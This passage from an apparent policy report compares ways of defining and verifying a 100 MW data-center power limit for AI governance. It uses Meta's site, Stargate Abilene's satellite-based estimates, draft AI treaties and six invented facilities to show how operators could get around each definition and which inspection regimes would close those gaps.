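The chips in the test were rated at 400 W each, or about 102 kW combined, roughly a thousandth of a 100 MW site. The team included staff from Emerald AI, which makes the software. The team took its power readings from the chips rather than a utility meter. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a follow-up test on a 130 kW cluster that used rack meters to check the chip readings.

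The Phoenix result implies that an operator could keep a site below a metered cap without rebuilding it, but could also lower the reading for an announced inspection. A regulator would therefore need the meter to record continuously.

A regulator shouldn't treat a software power limit as a substitute for a meter. Ujeniya and colleagues found that H200 chips with a 200 W limit drew about 250 W in a test that kept their memory busy. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports that AMD's MI300X chips didn't reliably stay within limits below 400 W.

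### The case for metering

A metered cap doesn't penalize an operator for keeping spare equipment or reserving capacity for growth. A nameplate cap that counted a second power path would push the owner to remove that path and accept more outages. A cap on approved capacity would count capacity that goes unused, and the 54 Texas data centers described earlier left a large share of their approved capacity unused for years.

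Metering also records changes in use that a rating can't show. The two Berkeley cases for 2030 have identical equipment but differ by 133 TWh in electricity use. If a company runs its inference servers harder, its metered power rises even though its nameplate and contracted power stay the same.

Metering requires few assumptions, because the inspector doesn't have to know the PUE, how closely the chips approach their ratings or how much of the hall is full. Utilities meter their customers for billing, so sites that take all their power from the grid already have much of the equipment.

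### Chips that could be turned up

A metered cap's weakness is that it leaves the installed chips in place. At Meta's site, engineers first set each chip's power limit to 960 W, then raised it to 1,020 W after measuring how much power a rack used. If they raised the limit to the maximum of 1,200 W on all 83,000 chips, the chips could draw another 15 MW. The servers can apply a new limit in less than a second, but the switchboards may not be able to carry the extra load.

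That step would add only about 5% to the site's computing, judging by the simulated curve. Idle chips could add much more. An operator with 200 MW of equipment could stay under a 100 MW annual cap by running the equipment for only part of the year, then keep it running when an important project needed it. A yearly reading might reveal the violation months after the project finished. With live 15-minute readings, a regulator could see the change the same day, but would still need the authority to make the operator stop.

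A metered cap may encourage companies to install more chips. Meta's planners calculated that a 150 MW site could support about 74,000 GB200 chips at 1,200 W each or 86,000 at 960 W. The 86,000 chips would do about 11% more computing in total on the same power. Under a metered cap, other operators would have the same reason to buy more chips and run each at lower power. If the cap later lapsed, they could raise all of them to full power, and would have about 16% more chips than the cap could have supported at that level.

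### Lowering the reading without computing less

Moving the meter is the simplest way to lower a reading. If a site draws 100 MW for its computers through one utility account and 20 MW for cooling through another, a regulator who checks only the first account will miss a sixth of the site's power. A meter at the grid connection also does not record power generated on site, such as by the turbines at Colossus 2.

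A battery can hide short peaks from the meter. The site that alternates between 120 and 30 MW could show a steady 105 MW by discharging the battery at 15 MW for 50 seconds and recharging it during the pause. Ignoring losses, this takes only about 0.2 MWh of usable storage. The site's highest one-second reading would then fall below a 110 MW cap without slowing any chips, but its 15-minute reading wouldn't change.

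Smoothing also removes the regular pulses that can reveal a training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a second meter on the battery, because a battery that cancels the pulses has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. The proposal is based on synthetic data, so its performance at a real site is unknown.

Meta smooths its load with software instead. When the chips pause, the software runs meaningless calculations on them that can draw nearly 800 W per chip. An operator wouldn't want to waste power like this under a tight cap, but might do so before the cap took effect if the government planned to base each site's limit on its past consumption.

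Companies can also move work to another site. EPRI reports that developers have synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. A run that needs 150 MW could therefore use two sites of 75 MW each, and both would comply with a 100 MW cap. In the follow-up to the Phoenix test, the operators shifted work between regions, which lowers the reading at one site and raises it at another. Even a national ceiling would not count the power used by work moved abroad.

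## Stargate Abilene: checking power from outside

Meter readings come from operators, or from researchers an operator has let in. A foreign government checking a power limit may have no such access and would have to start from what it can see and read for itself. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient test of how much a government could learn this way, because analysts have followed the site since workers began clearing the land in 2024. It is also an easy test, because Texas authorities publish building and air-quality filings and the companies involved discuss the site in public.

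The developer Crusoe built the eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus had 824 MW of IT power by November 2026, or 103 MW per building.

### Six estimates of one building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes six sources for the power of the campus. Some are direct reports of its capacity, and others are estimates from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. After comparing them, Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The choice matters because any error repeats in all eight buildings:

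| Estimate | Facility power per building | Whole campus | Peak PUE if IT power is 103 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 139 MW | 1,112 MW | 1.35 |
| Chosen | 147 MW | 1,176 MW | 1.43 |
| Middle of the range | 165 MW | 1,316 MW | 1.60 |
| Highest | 190 MW | 1,520 MW | 1.84 |

Taking the middle of the range would add 140 MW to the estimate for the campus, which is more than a 100 MW cap would allow an entire site. The last column supports the lower choice, because a peak PUE of 1.84 would be surprisingly poor for a new building.

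Companies don't all use the same definition when they report a site's power. For example, the developer of another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, gives the site's size as 1.4 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI converts that to about 2 GW of facility power, allowing for hot summers and a cooling system that saves water but uses more electricity.

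The chips provide another check. Crusoe has disclosed that each Abilene building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each can draw up to 1.2 kW, like the GB200 chips at Meta's site, the building needs

50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 = 104 MW of IT power.

Crusoe had reported 103 MW. In September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each. The three figures agree almost exactly, but all depend on what Crusoe and Oracle chose to disclose. A government that distrusted both companies would want an estimate that uses none of their numbers.

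### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate the load from the cooling equipment. The analyst first identifies the type of equipment. At Abilene, satellite images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI recognizes as air-cooled chillers. Counting the fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.

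The analyst then counts the units and notes the number of fans on each, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Epoch AI has fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with separate models for chillers and cooling towers. These convert the measurements into the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

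facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the method. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. Dividing by an assumed overhead of 1.1 gives 191 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by Google's default peak PUE of 1.2 gives 230 MW of facility power. Without knowing the overhead, an analyst could still place IT power between 175 and 210.5 MW.

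With a default peak PUE, the analyst doesn't need the operator's declared figure. But the result is only the load the building could cool, because images don't show which chillers are spares or whether the racks inside are full.

### How wrong the estimate can be

A permit for the Omaha building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. That corresponds to 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion, which is within 1% of the model's result. The model was also nearly perfect in Epoch AI's one other case with a known cooling capacity. These checks test only the first step, not the overhead or peak PUE.

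Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI hasn't seen an error that large in practice.

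Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was so unrealistic for a building of that size that it exposed the mistake. A similar mistake that turned 80 MW into 120 MW would have looked plausible. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

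Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The table applies this margin of error to a 100 MW limit on IT power.

| Estimated IT power | Range within a factor of 1.4 | Over a 100 MW limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 43–84 MW | Probably not |
| 90 MW | 64–126 MW | Unclear |
| 120 MW | 86–168 MW | Unclear |
| 150 MW | 107–210 MW | Probably |

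An estimate between 71 and 140 MW doesn't settle whether a site is over the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, a site estimated at 120 MW has about a 75% chance of being over. That would justify asking for an inspection, but hardly a penalty. The estimate would have to be about 154 MW for 95% confidence that the site is over the limit.

The same 120 MW estimate would be more useful for checking a limit on facility power. Even the low end of its range, 86 MW of IT power, corresponds to 103 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

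Abilene as a whole is far above the 100 MW limit on any interpretation, since even 824 MW divided by 1.4 is 589 MW. But a single building, at 103 MW, is so close to the limit that no estimate from cooling equipment could show whether it complied.

Sites missing from the count also matter for an aggregate ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's installed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest could be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less publicity.

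### Finished buildings that weren't running

On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of the eight Abilene buildings were operating, with 600 MW of facility power. Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power and cut its estimate back to two buildings and about 300 MW of facility power, according to its April 22 *Changelog* entry. The first estimate was too high even though the image behind it was accurate. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two, which was one clue that they weren't fully running.

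Dates remain the weakest part of the Abilene record. Oracle's September statement covers 618 of the 824 MW. The date for the other 206 MW, in Buildings 7 and 8, is estimated by comparison with an earlier building. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly the same as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 had started up seven months later, in April, so Building 8 should be ready by early November. But the same timeline lists Building 3 as starting in late May, which would move Building 8 to late November.

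Even a building that has opened may draw little power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a report by The Information that the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The site had between 103 and 206 MW of IT power that winter, according to Epoch AI's timeline. Its metered power would have been a small fraction of that on the days it was offline, but satellite images would still have shown the same chillers.

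### What each definition requires from the host state

| Definition | What outsiders can estimate alone | What could settle the question | What the host state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate power | Rough totals from turbines and chillers in images | Equipment plates and data sheets | Inspectors on the site |
| Contracted capacity | An upper bound from the size of the substation | The connection agreement | Access to the grid company's records |
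| IT power | A figure within a factor of 1.4, four times out of five | A count of servers and their ratings | Inspectors in the computer rooms |
| Facility power | The IT estimate times an assumed peak PUE | Inspection of the power and cooling equipment | Inspectors on the site |
| Metered power | Signs of activity, such as heat | Sealed meters on every source of supply | Permanent meters and repeated visits |

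Satellites need nothing from the host state, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires the cooperation of its utilities. Permits are available only where local governments publish them. At Abilene, they include an air permit application with blueprints of the first two buildings. A government with something to hide could stop publishing such documents. Ordinary building customs can also hide equipment from above. In China, for example, substations are often covered by a building, while in the United States they usually stand in the open.

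As at Colossus, grid records would show only part of the site's power supply. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that the site has 360 MW of gas turbines, finished in January 2026, as well as a connection to the Texas grid. The turbines could supply almost a third of the campus's facility power, though Cleanview expects them to become backups as the grid supply grows. The first substation had a capacity of 200 MW, while two buildings at full load need 294 MW. An outsider who relied on that substation's capacity in late 2025 would have underestimated how much power the site could use.

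Turbine orders are also a poor guide. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines of one model, totaling nearly 1 GW, without specifying where they will go. Cleanview notes that these plus the 180 MW of another model at Abilene would match the planned 1.2 GW, so most or all of them could be meant for the site. If that inference is wrong, counting the whole order would overstate the site's generating capacity by several hundred megawatts.

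Images show which buildings are next to each other but not who controls them. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. The two sites would count as one campus of about 2.1 GW under an aggregation rule based on location, but as two under a rule based on the user. An inspector would need the leases to apply the user-based rule.

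Sealed meters are the only real option for checking metered power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a few standard meters could measure a whole site, if inspectors also searched for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could compare the readings with the capacity of the site's cooling and electrical equipment. If the meters never showed more than 90 MW at a site whose chillers could remove 250 MW of heat, the operator might be waiting for more servers, but inspectors would have good reason to look for an unmetered cable.

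### Finding sites that nobody has declared

An outsider must first know where to look. Epoch AI learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a news report, then searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. It recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

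These features become less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 10 MW site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a shipping container. They cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every smaller one.

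Electricity records have a similar problem, because a suspicious load may be a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out clusters equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, or about 10 to 100 MW, if the owner is trying to hide them. A secret site near a 100 MW limit would be hard to conceal, but outsiders would also struggle to prove that none existed.

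### Power in draft AI agreements

Proposals for international AI agreements mostly use power to find data centers, and set limits on computation or chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility.

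Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four specify thresholds, but none in megawatts. Megawatt limits appear in domestic measures, such as New York's order and the federal moratorium bill.

The drafters want to catch clusters too small to see from outside. Sixteen H100 chips fit in two servers with a combined rating of about 20 kW, so a 100 MW power limit would be roughly 5,000 times looser than a 16-chip limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because a site with 5,000 H100 chips needs only about 6 MW. Few companies make AI chips, which also makes the chips easier to track from the factory.

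Two of the proposals come closer to a power limit because they cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. By Epoch AI's count of 8-bit operations, Abilene can perform about 2 × 10²¹ per second with its 824 MW of IT power. On the same chips, the higher limit would correspond to

824 MW ÷ 20.2 ≈ 41 MW of IT power,

and the lower one to about 4 MW. A drafter could write 41 MW into a treaty in place of the higher limit, but the equivalence wouldn't last. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, a cluster of that speed will need less than 8 MW in five years, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect.

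Power data is more clearly useful for finding undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues want to combine electricity data with satellite images of transmission lines, then send inspectors wherever the load is unusually large. They suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center. An owner could bury the transmission lines, but the digging would be slow and visible from space. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

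Other proposals put more weight on remote sensing and counting chips. *Article II*, part of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, includes satellite, aerial and thermal imaging among the means countries may use to check on each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors counting the chips in server rooms and satellites detecting undeclared construction.

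Power measurements could also help inspectors check sites that a country has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses "power accounting", in which an inspector compares a site's expected draw with its actual draw to find undeclared chips. For example, 40,000 chips like those at Abilene would need at most about 84 MW of IT power. If an operator declared that many chips but a sealed meter on the IT supply read 100 MW, the unexplained 16 MW would be enough to run nearly 8,000 more.

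*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that aren't yet good enough, such as meters built into chips to count their computation. Ordinary power meters, by contrast, already exist. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a meter outside the operator's control that took two readings a second could usually detect a large training run. Measuring the amount of computation is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that even a fully trusted power meter limits hidden computation only weakly unless the inspector has further access.

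## Six facilities under the same 100-megawatt limit

The table compares six invented facilities, using illustrative figures in megawatts. Comparing real data centers wouldn't isolate the effect of a definition, because they differ in age, location and purpose. Nameplate power covers the whole facility's equipment without spares, IT power covers the servers installed so far, and metered power is the facility's average draw over a year. Bold figures exceed the 100 MW limit.

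| Facility | Nameplate | Contracted | IT | Metered average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: efficient AI training site | **130** | **115** | 92 | 88 |
| B: older site with many tenants | **130** | **120** | 80 | 55 |
| C: new site still filling | 70 | **200** | 50 | 40 |
| D: off-grid campus | **420** | 0 | **300** | **330** |
| E: two adjoining sites with separate owners, each | 85 | 75 | 60 | 58 |
| F: mostly idle reserve cluster | **250** | **210** | **170** | 60 |
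| *Facilities over the limit* | *4* | *4* | *2* | *1* |
| E, with an aggregation rule that joins the two sites | **170** | **150** | **120** | **116** |
| *Facilities over the limit with that rule* | *5* | *5* | *3* | *2* |

Without the aggregation rule, four of the six facilities exceed a limit on nameplate power (all but C and E), and four exceed a limit on contracted capacity (all but D and E). Only D and F exceed a limit on IT power, and only D exceeds a limit on average metered power. With the rule, E is the only facility that exceeds the limit under all four definitions.

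### What moves a site across the line

A and B exceed the limit on contracted capacity but not on IT power because of overhead. If A has a peak PUE of 1.15, it needs about 106 MW at full load. B has fewer servers but needs 120 MW because its peak PUE is 1.5. Better cooling could lower B's peak PUE to 1.25 and its full load to 100 MW. To get under 100 MW, A would need a peak PUE below 1.09, which is Google's average over a whole year. The nameplate figures are even higher because the machines never all reach their ratings at the same time. At Meta's 150 MW site, the racks' combined ratings were nearly 50% above their power budget.

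**Unused reservation** puts C over the limit only on contracted capacity, because its owner has reserved 200 MW but installed equipment for 70 MW. Unused capacity is common in Texas, where Rosenberg and colleagues found that sites' highest draw leveled off at 40 to 50% of approved capacity. The contract does give early warning that C may grow. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a 200 MW connection could support 167 MW of IT power.

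**Off-grid supply** has the opposite effect on D, which has no contract. D's real counterpart is Colossus 2, which ran without grid power in mid-2026. Such sites are still rare. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counts 59 planned or operating US data centers with about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned capacity in the country. Only about 2 GW of that was running in mid-2026, three quarters of it at the two Colossus sites.

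F stays under a limit on average metered power because its cluster is idle for most of the year. The cluster could draw about 204 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, but it averages 60 MW. A is idle less, but still enough to bring its average down to 88 MW. If the limit applied to the highest 15 minutes of the year, A would exceed it at about 106 MW, and F would exceed it after a single hour at full power.

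**Ownership** is the only reason that E escapes, and the remedy depends on how the aggregation rule treats it.

### Joining two sites with different owners

The second count in the table assumes a rule like the one in New York's executive order, which groups contiguous sites regardless of who owns them. Under other rules, E might count as two sites.

Florida Statutes' *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026) covers customers whose monthly peak, measured as the highest 15-minute average, is at least 50 MW at a single location. It counts all colocation tenants at a location together, so B's tenants would count as one load. It also bars a customer from splitting a load at one location into smaller connections. But E's two owners would normally be two customers, and the law doesn't specify whether adjoining plots are a single location, so it probably wouldn't cover E.

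The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, uses a definition based on physical connections instead. According to FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, it covers a load at a single site connected through one or more shared points. Facility E could count as one load if its halves shared a substation, whoever owned each half. The threshold is 50 MW for connections above 69 kilovolts and 10 MW for those at or below it, so a developer with a 40 MW project could stay under the threshold by connecting above 69 kilovolts.

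According to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*, the draft Dutch ban covered buildings that function together as a single entity, but not a cluster of small data centers that operate independently. E's two halves might count as a single entity if they trained one model together, but an inspector would need to know what the computers were doing to apply this test.

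The developer Pure DC is building three towers in Amsterdam, and Microsoft will be the only tenant, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. W.Media's *Microsoft’s upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns* lists each tower at 26 MW. Together they come to 78 MW, above the 70 MW threshold in the Dutch definition of a hyperscale. The towers have separate permits, and the province says they don't legally meet the criteria for a hyperscale, according to Dutch News' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026).

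Splitting the permits may not have been necessary, though, because the towers occupy less than the 10 hectares in the definition and the plans date from 2016, before the ban. The province later accepted that the project could be considered a single data center, but still relied on the 2016 date. Techzine's *Google to construct two Dutch data centers despite national ban* reports a simpler example from 2022, when Google planned to shrink two sites to less than 10 hectares to avoid the ban.

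### The six as an aggregate ceiling

An aggregate ceiling doesn't need to settle whether E is one site or two, because both halves add to the total anyway. The definition still changes the total and each facility's share of it:

| Facility | Nameplate | Contracted | IT | Metered average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 (11%) | 115 (14%) | 92 (11%) | 88 (13%) |
| B | 130 (11%) | 120 (15%) | 80 (10%) | 55 (8%) |
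| C | 70 (6%) | 200 (25%) | 50 (6%) | 40 (6%) |
| D | 420 (36%) | 0 (0%) | 300 (37%) | 330 (48%) |
| E, both sites | 170 (15%) | 150 (19%) | 120 (15%) | 116 (17%) |
| F | 250 (21%) | 210 (26%) | 170 (21%) | 60 (9%) |
| **Total** | **1,170** | **795** | **812** | **689** |

Under an 800 MW ceiling, the six facilities would comply on contracted capacity and metered power, slightly exceed the ceiling on IT power, and exceed it by 370 MW on nameplate power.

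The contracted and IT totals differ by only 2%, but this is a coincidence. The contracted total leaves out D, the largest campus, but C's unused reservation offsets most of that omission. An official who compared the two totals might wrongly conclude that the grid records were complete.

The shares matter if a government hands out allowances according to past size, because the owners would then have reason to argue for different definitions. Suppose the government lowers the ceiling to 600 MW and divides that among the six facilities. If shares are based on contracted capacity, C would get 151 MW, three times the IT power it has installed, and D would get nothing. If they are based on metered power, D would get 287 MW and C would get 35 MW, less than C already uses.

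The definitions also leave different amounts of room for growth. If C filled up and F ran at full power all year, the metered total could rise from 689 to about 990 MW, while the contracted total would stay at 795 MW.

If a government counted only sites above 100 MW to save work, and treated E as two sites, the metered total would include only D, which is less than half of the real total. A lower cutoff would mean checking many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

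### The cheapest way under the limit

If the aggregation rule depends on ownership, splitting a campus among several owners is the cheapest way to avoid a site limit under any definition of power. D's owner could sell the campus to five separate companies, each with 84 MW of nameplate power, 60 MW of IT power and an average draw of 66 MW. The legal fees would be tiny compared with the cost of the chips, and the campus could do as much computing as before.

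A rule based on location would prevent that workaround. The table ranks the definitions by how easily an operator could get around them with such a rule in place, from easiest to hardest.

| Definition | Cheapest route | Largest site that can use it without computing less |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | Give back unused capacity, or generate the excess on site | No limit |
| IT power | Reclassify fans and pumps, or declare a false PUE | About 105 to 117 MW |
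| Nameplate power | Lower the servers' ratings to the most they actually draw | About 116 MW |
| Metered average | Run the chips at lower power or for fewer hours | Barely above 100 MW |

**Contracted capacity.** C can comply by giving back 100 MW that it doesn't use, losing the right to grow but no computing. A draws about 106 MW at full load, so it needs about 6 MW of its own generation, and the price of turbines is unlikely to stop it. Thomas reports that Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion, or about $1 million per MW. At that price, A's turbines would cost about $6 million before installation and fuel. Thomas also estimates that an AI data center earns $10 to 12 million per MW each year, so cutting its load by 6 MW instead would cost A about $60 to 70 million in annual revenue.

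**IT power.** The range in the table comes from two earlier examples, one with 5 MW of fans on the boundary between IT equipment and cooling, and one with a false PUE of 1.4. Both lower the reported number without changing the computers, but neither helps a site as large as F. Its operator could instead move about 70 MW of idle servers into a warehouse, where none of the four definitions would count them. That is roughly 40,000 of the 1 kW chips from earlier examples. Some companies already store chips for lack of power. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. A limit on the number of chips would count F's stored servers.

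**Nameplate power.** The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured never drew more than 86% of their rated power during training. If the manufacturer lowered the ratings to match and the regulator accepted the new ratings, A's nameplate power would fall from 130 MW to about 112 MW at best. A would then have to remove about 11% of its equipment to get under the 100 MW limit, which would reduce its computing capacity.

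**Metered power** is the only definition under which the cheapest legal response mainly reduces computing. A small cut slows training only slightly, since a chip in Meta's simulations kept 95% of its training speed with a 17% lower power limit. But D would have to cut its average draw by 230 MW. Thomas estimates that this much capacity earns at least $2.3 billion a year, so D's owner would have a strong reason to hide a cable or generator from the inspectors instead. F complies without changing anything and can keep all its chips ready for use.

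Epoch AI estimates that the three largest AI sites each have more than 800 MW of IT power, so reclassifying a fan or lowering a rating would not bring them under the 100 MW limit. Their owners would have to split ownership of each site or, under a limit on contracted capacity, generate their own power.

### Counting the highest reading

A rule could close the gap between C and D by counting each site at the highest of its four readings. The six facilities would then total 1,300 MW, almost twice their average draw. The rule would catch every facility except E, and it would also catch E if an aggregation rule counted its two halves as one facility.

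In practice, the inspector needs only the nameplate and contracted figures. A whole facility's nameplate power should be at least as high as its IT or metered power, so the highest of the four figures is always the nameplate or the contracted one. If a meter reads more than the nameplate figure, someone has mislabeled or hidden equipment.

The inspector can also stop at the first figure above 100 MW. Grid records alone would be enough to identify A, B, C, F and the combined E as over the limit, but D would require an equipment inspection. Confirming that a site complies takes more work than finding one that doesn't, because the inspector has to see both figures, so most of the intrusion would fall on compliant sites.

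The rule's main drawback is that it covers many ordinary facilities. A, B and C all have less than 100 MW of IT power, and B's tenants may be banks and retailers with no interest in training AI. In Texas, many of the sites covered would be cryptocurrency mines. If the law applied to any large load, as the definitions in Florida and the Southwest Power Pool do, it would also cover smelters, paper mills and chip factories.

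The rule would at least encourage C to give up its unused reservation, which would free grid capacity for others.

### An IT limit backed by meters

The other combination limits IT power to 100 MW and requires a sealed meter on every source of supply. The operator declares its servers and their ratings, and the inspector checks whether the meter readings are consistent with the declaration. This combination catches D and F, and also E if an aggregation rule counts its halves as one facility. A, B and C pass, so it catches exactly the facilities that have more than 100 MW of computing equipment.

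A false declaration by D would show up in its meter readings. If D declared 95 MW of IT power, its average draw of 330 MW would imply a PUE of about 3.5, far higher than any ordinary data center's.

F's operator could make the same false declaration with less risk of detection, because a 60 MW reading is normal for a site with 95 MW of servers. But the site's cooling equipment could reveal that the declaration was false. A satellite estimate of 170 MW, accurate to within a factor of 1.4, would give a range of 121 to 238 MW. That whole range is above the limit, which would justify a visit to count the servers.

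An inefficient site could come under suspicion without breaking the rule. At full load, B draws 120 MW. An inspector who assumed a peak PUE of 1.2 would infer 100 MW of IT power, although B has only 80 MW. B's owner could correct the estimate by letting the inspector meter the IT supply separately.

The rule requires more access than checking contracts would. Inspectors need permanent meters, return visits to look for hidden cables, and sometimes entry to the computer rooms. They don't need to meter every chip, which Baker and colleagues warn could require redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest letting owners open a random sample of the meters to reassure them that the meters aren't spying devices, an idea borrowed from nuclear inspections.

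A meter fast enough to detect training, like the one simulated in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, would also reveal what kind of work an honest site was doing. A meter that stored only 15-minute averages would hide this but still show whether F had started up. Countries that wanted to limit training specifically would prefer the faster meter. Neither meter would measure the amount of computation well because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, the energy needed for each operation depends on the operator's choices.

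Fewer ordinary facilities would exceed a 100-megawatt limit on IT power. A smelter has no IT equipment to count, and only the installed servers in a half-empty data center would count. Large cryptocurrency mines would still exceed the limit unless the law exempted them, since their machines are computers. Sites below the limit would also have to accept meters, or the inspector couldn't check their declarations.

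F could comply without removing any servers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime in which inspectors have hardware switched off and continuously verify that it stays off. At F, inspectors could disconnect the cables that feed 70 MW of servers, seal the switches and place a sensor on each disconnected cable. The sensors would alert the inspectors as soon as the operator reconnected those servers, without revealing anything about the work on the remaining 100 MW.
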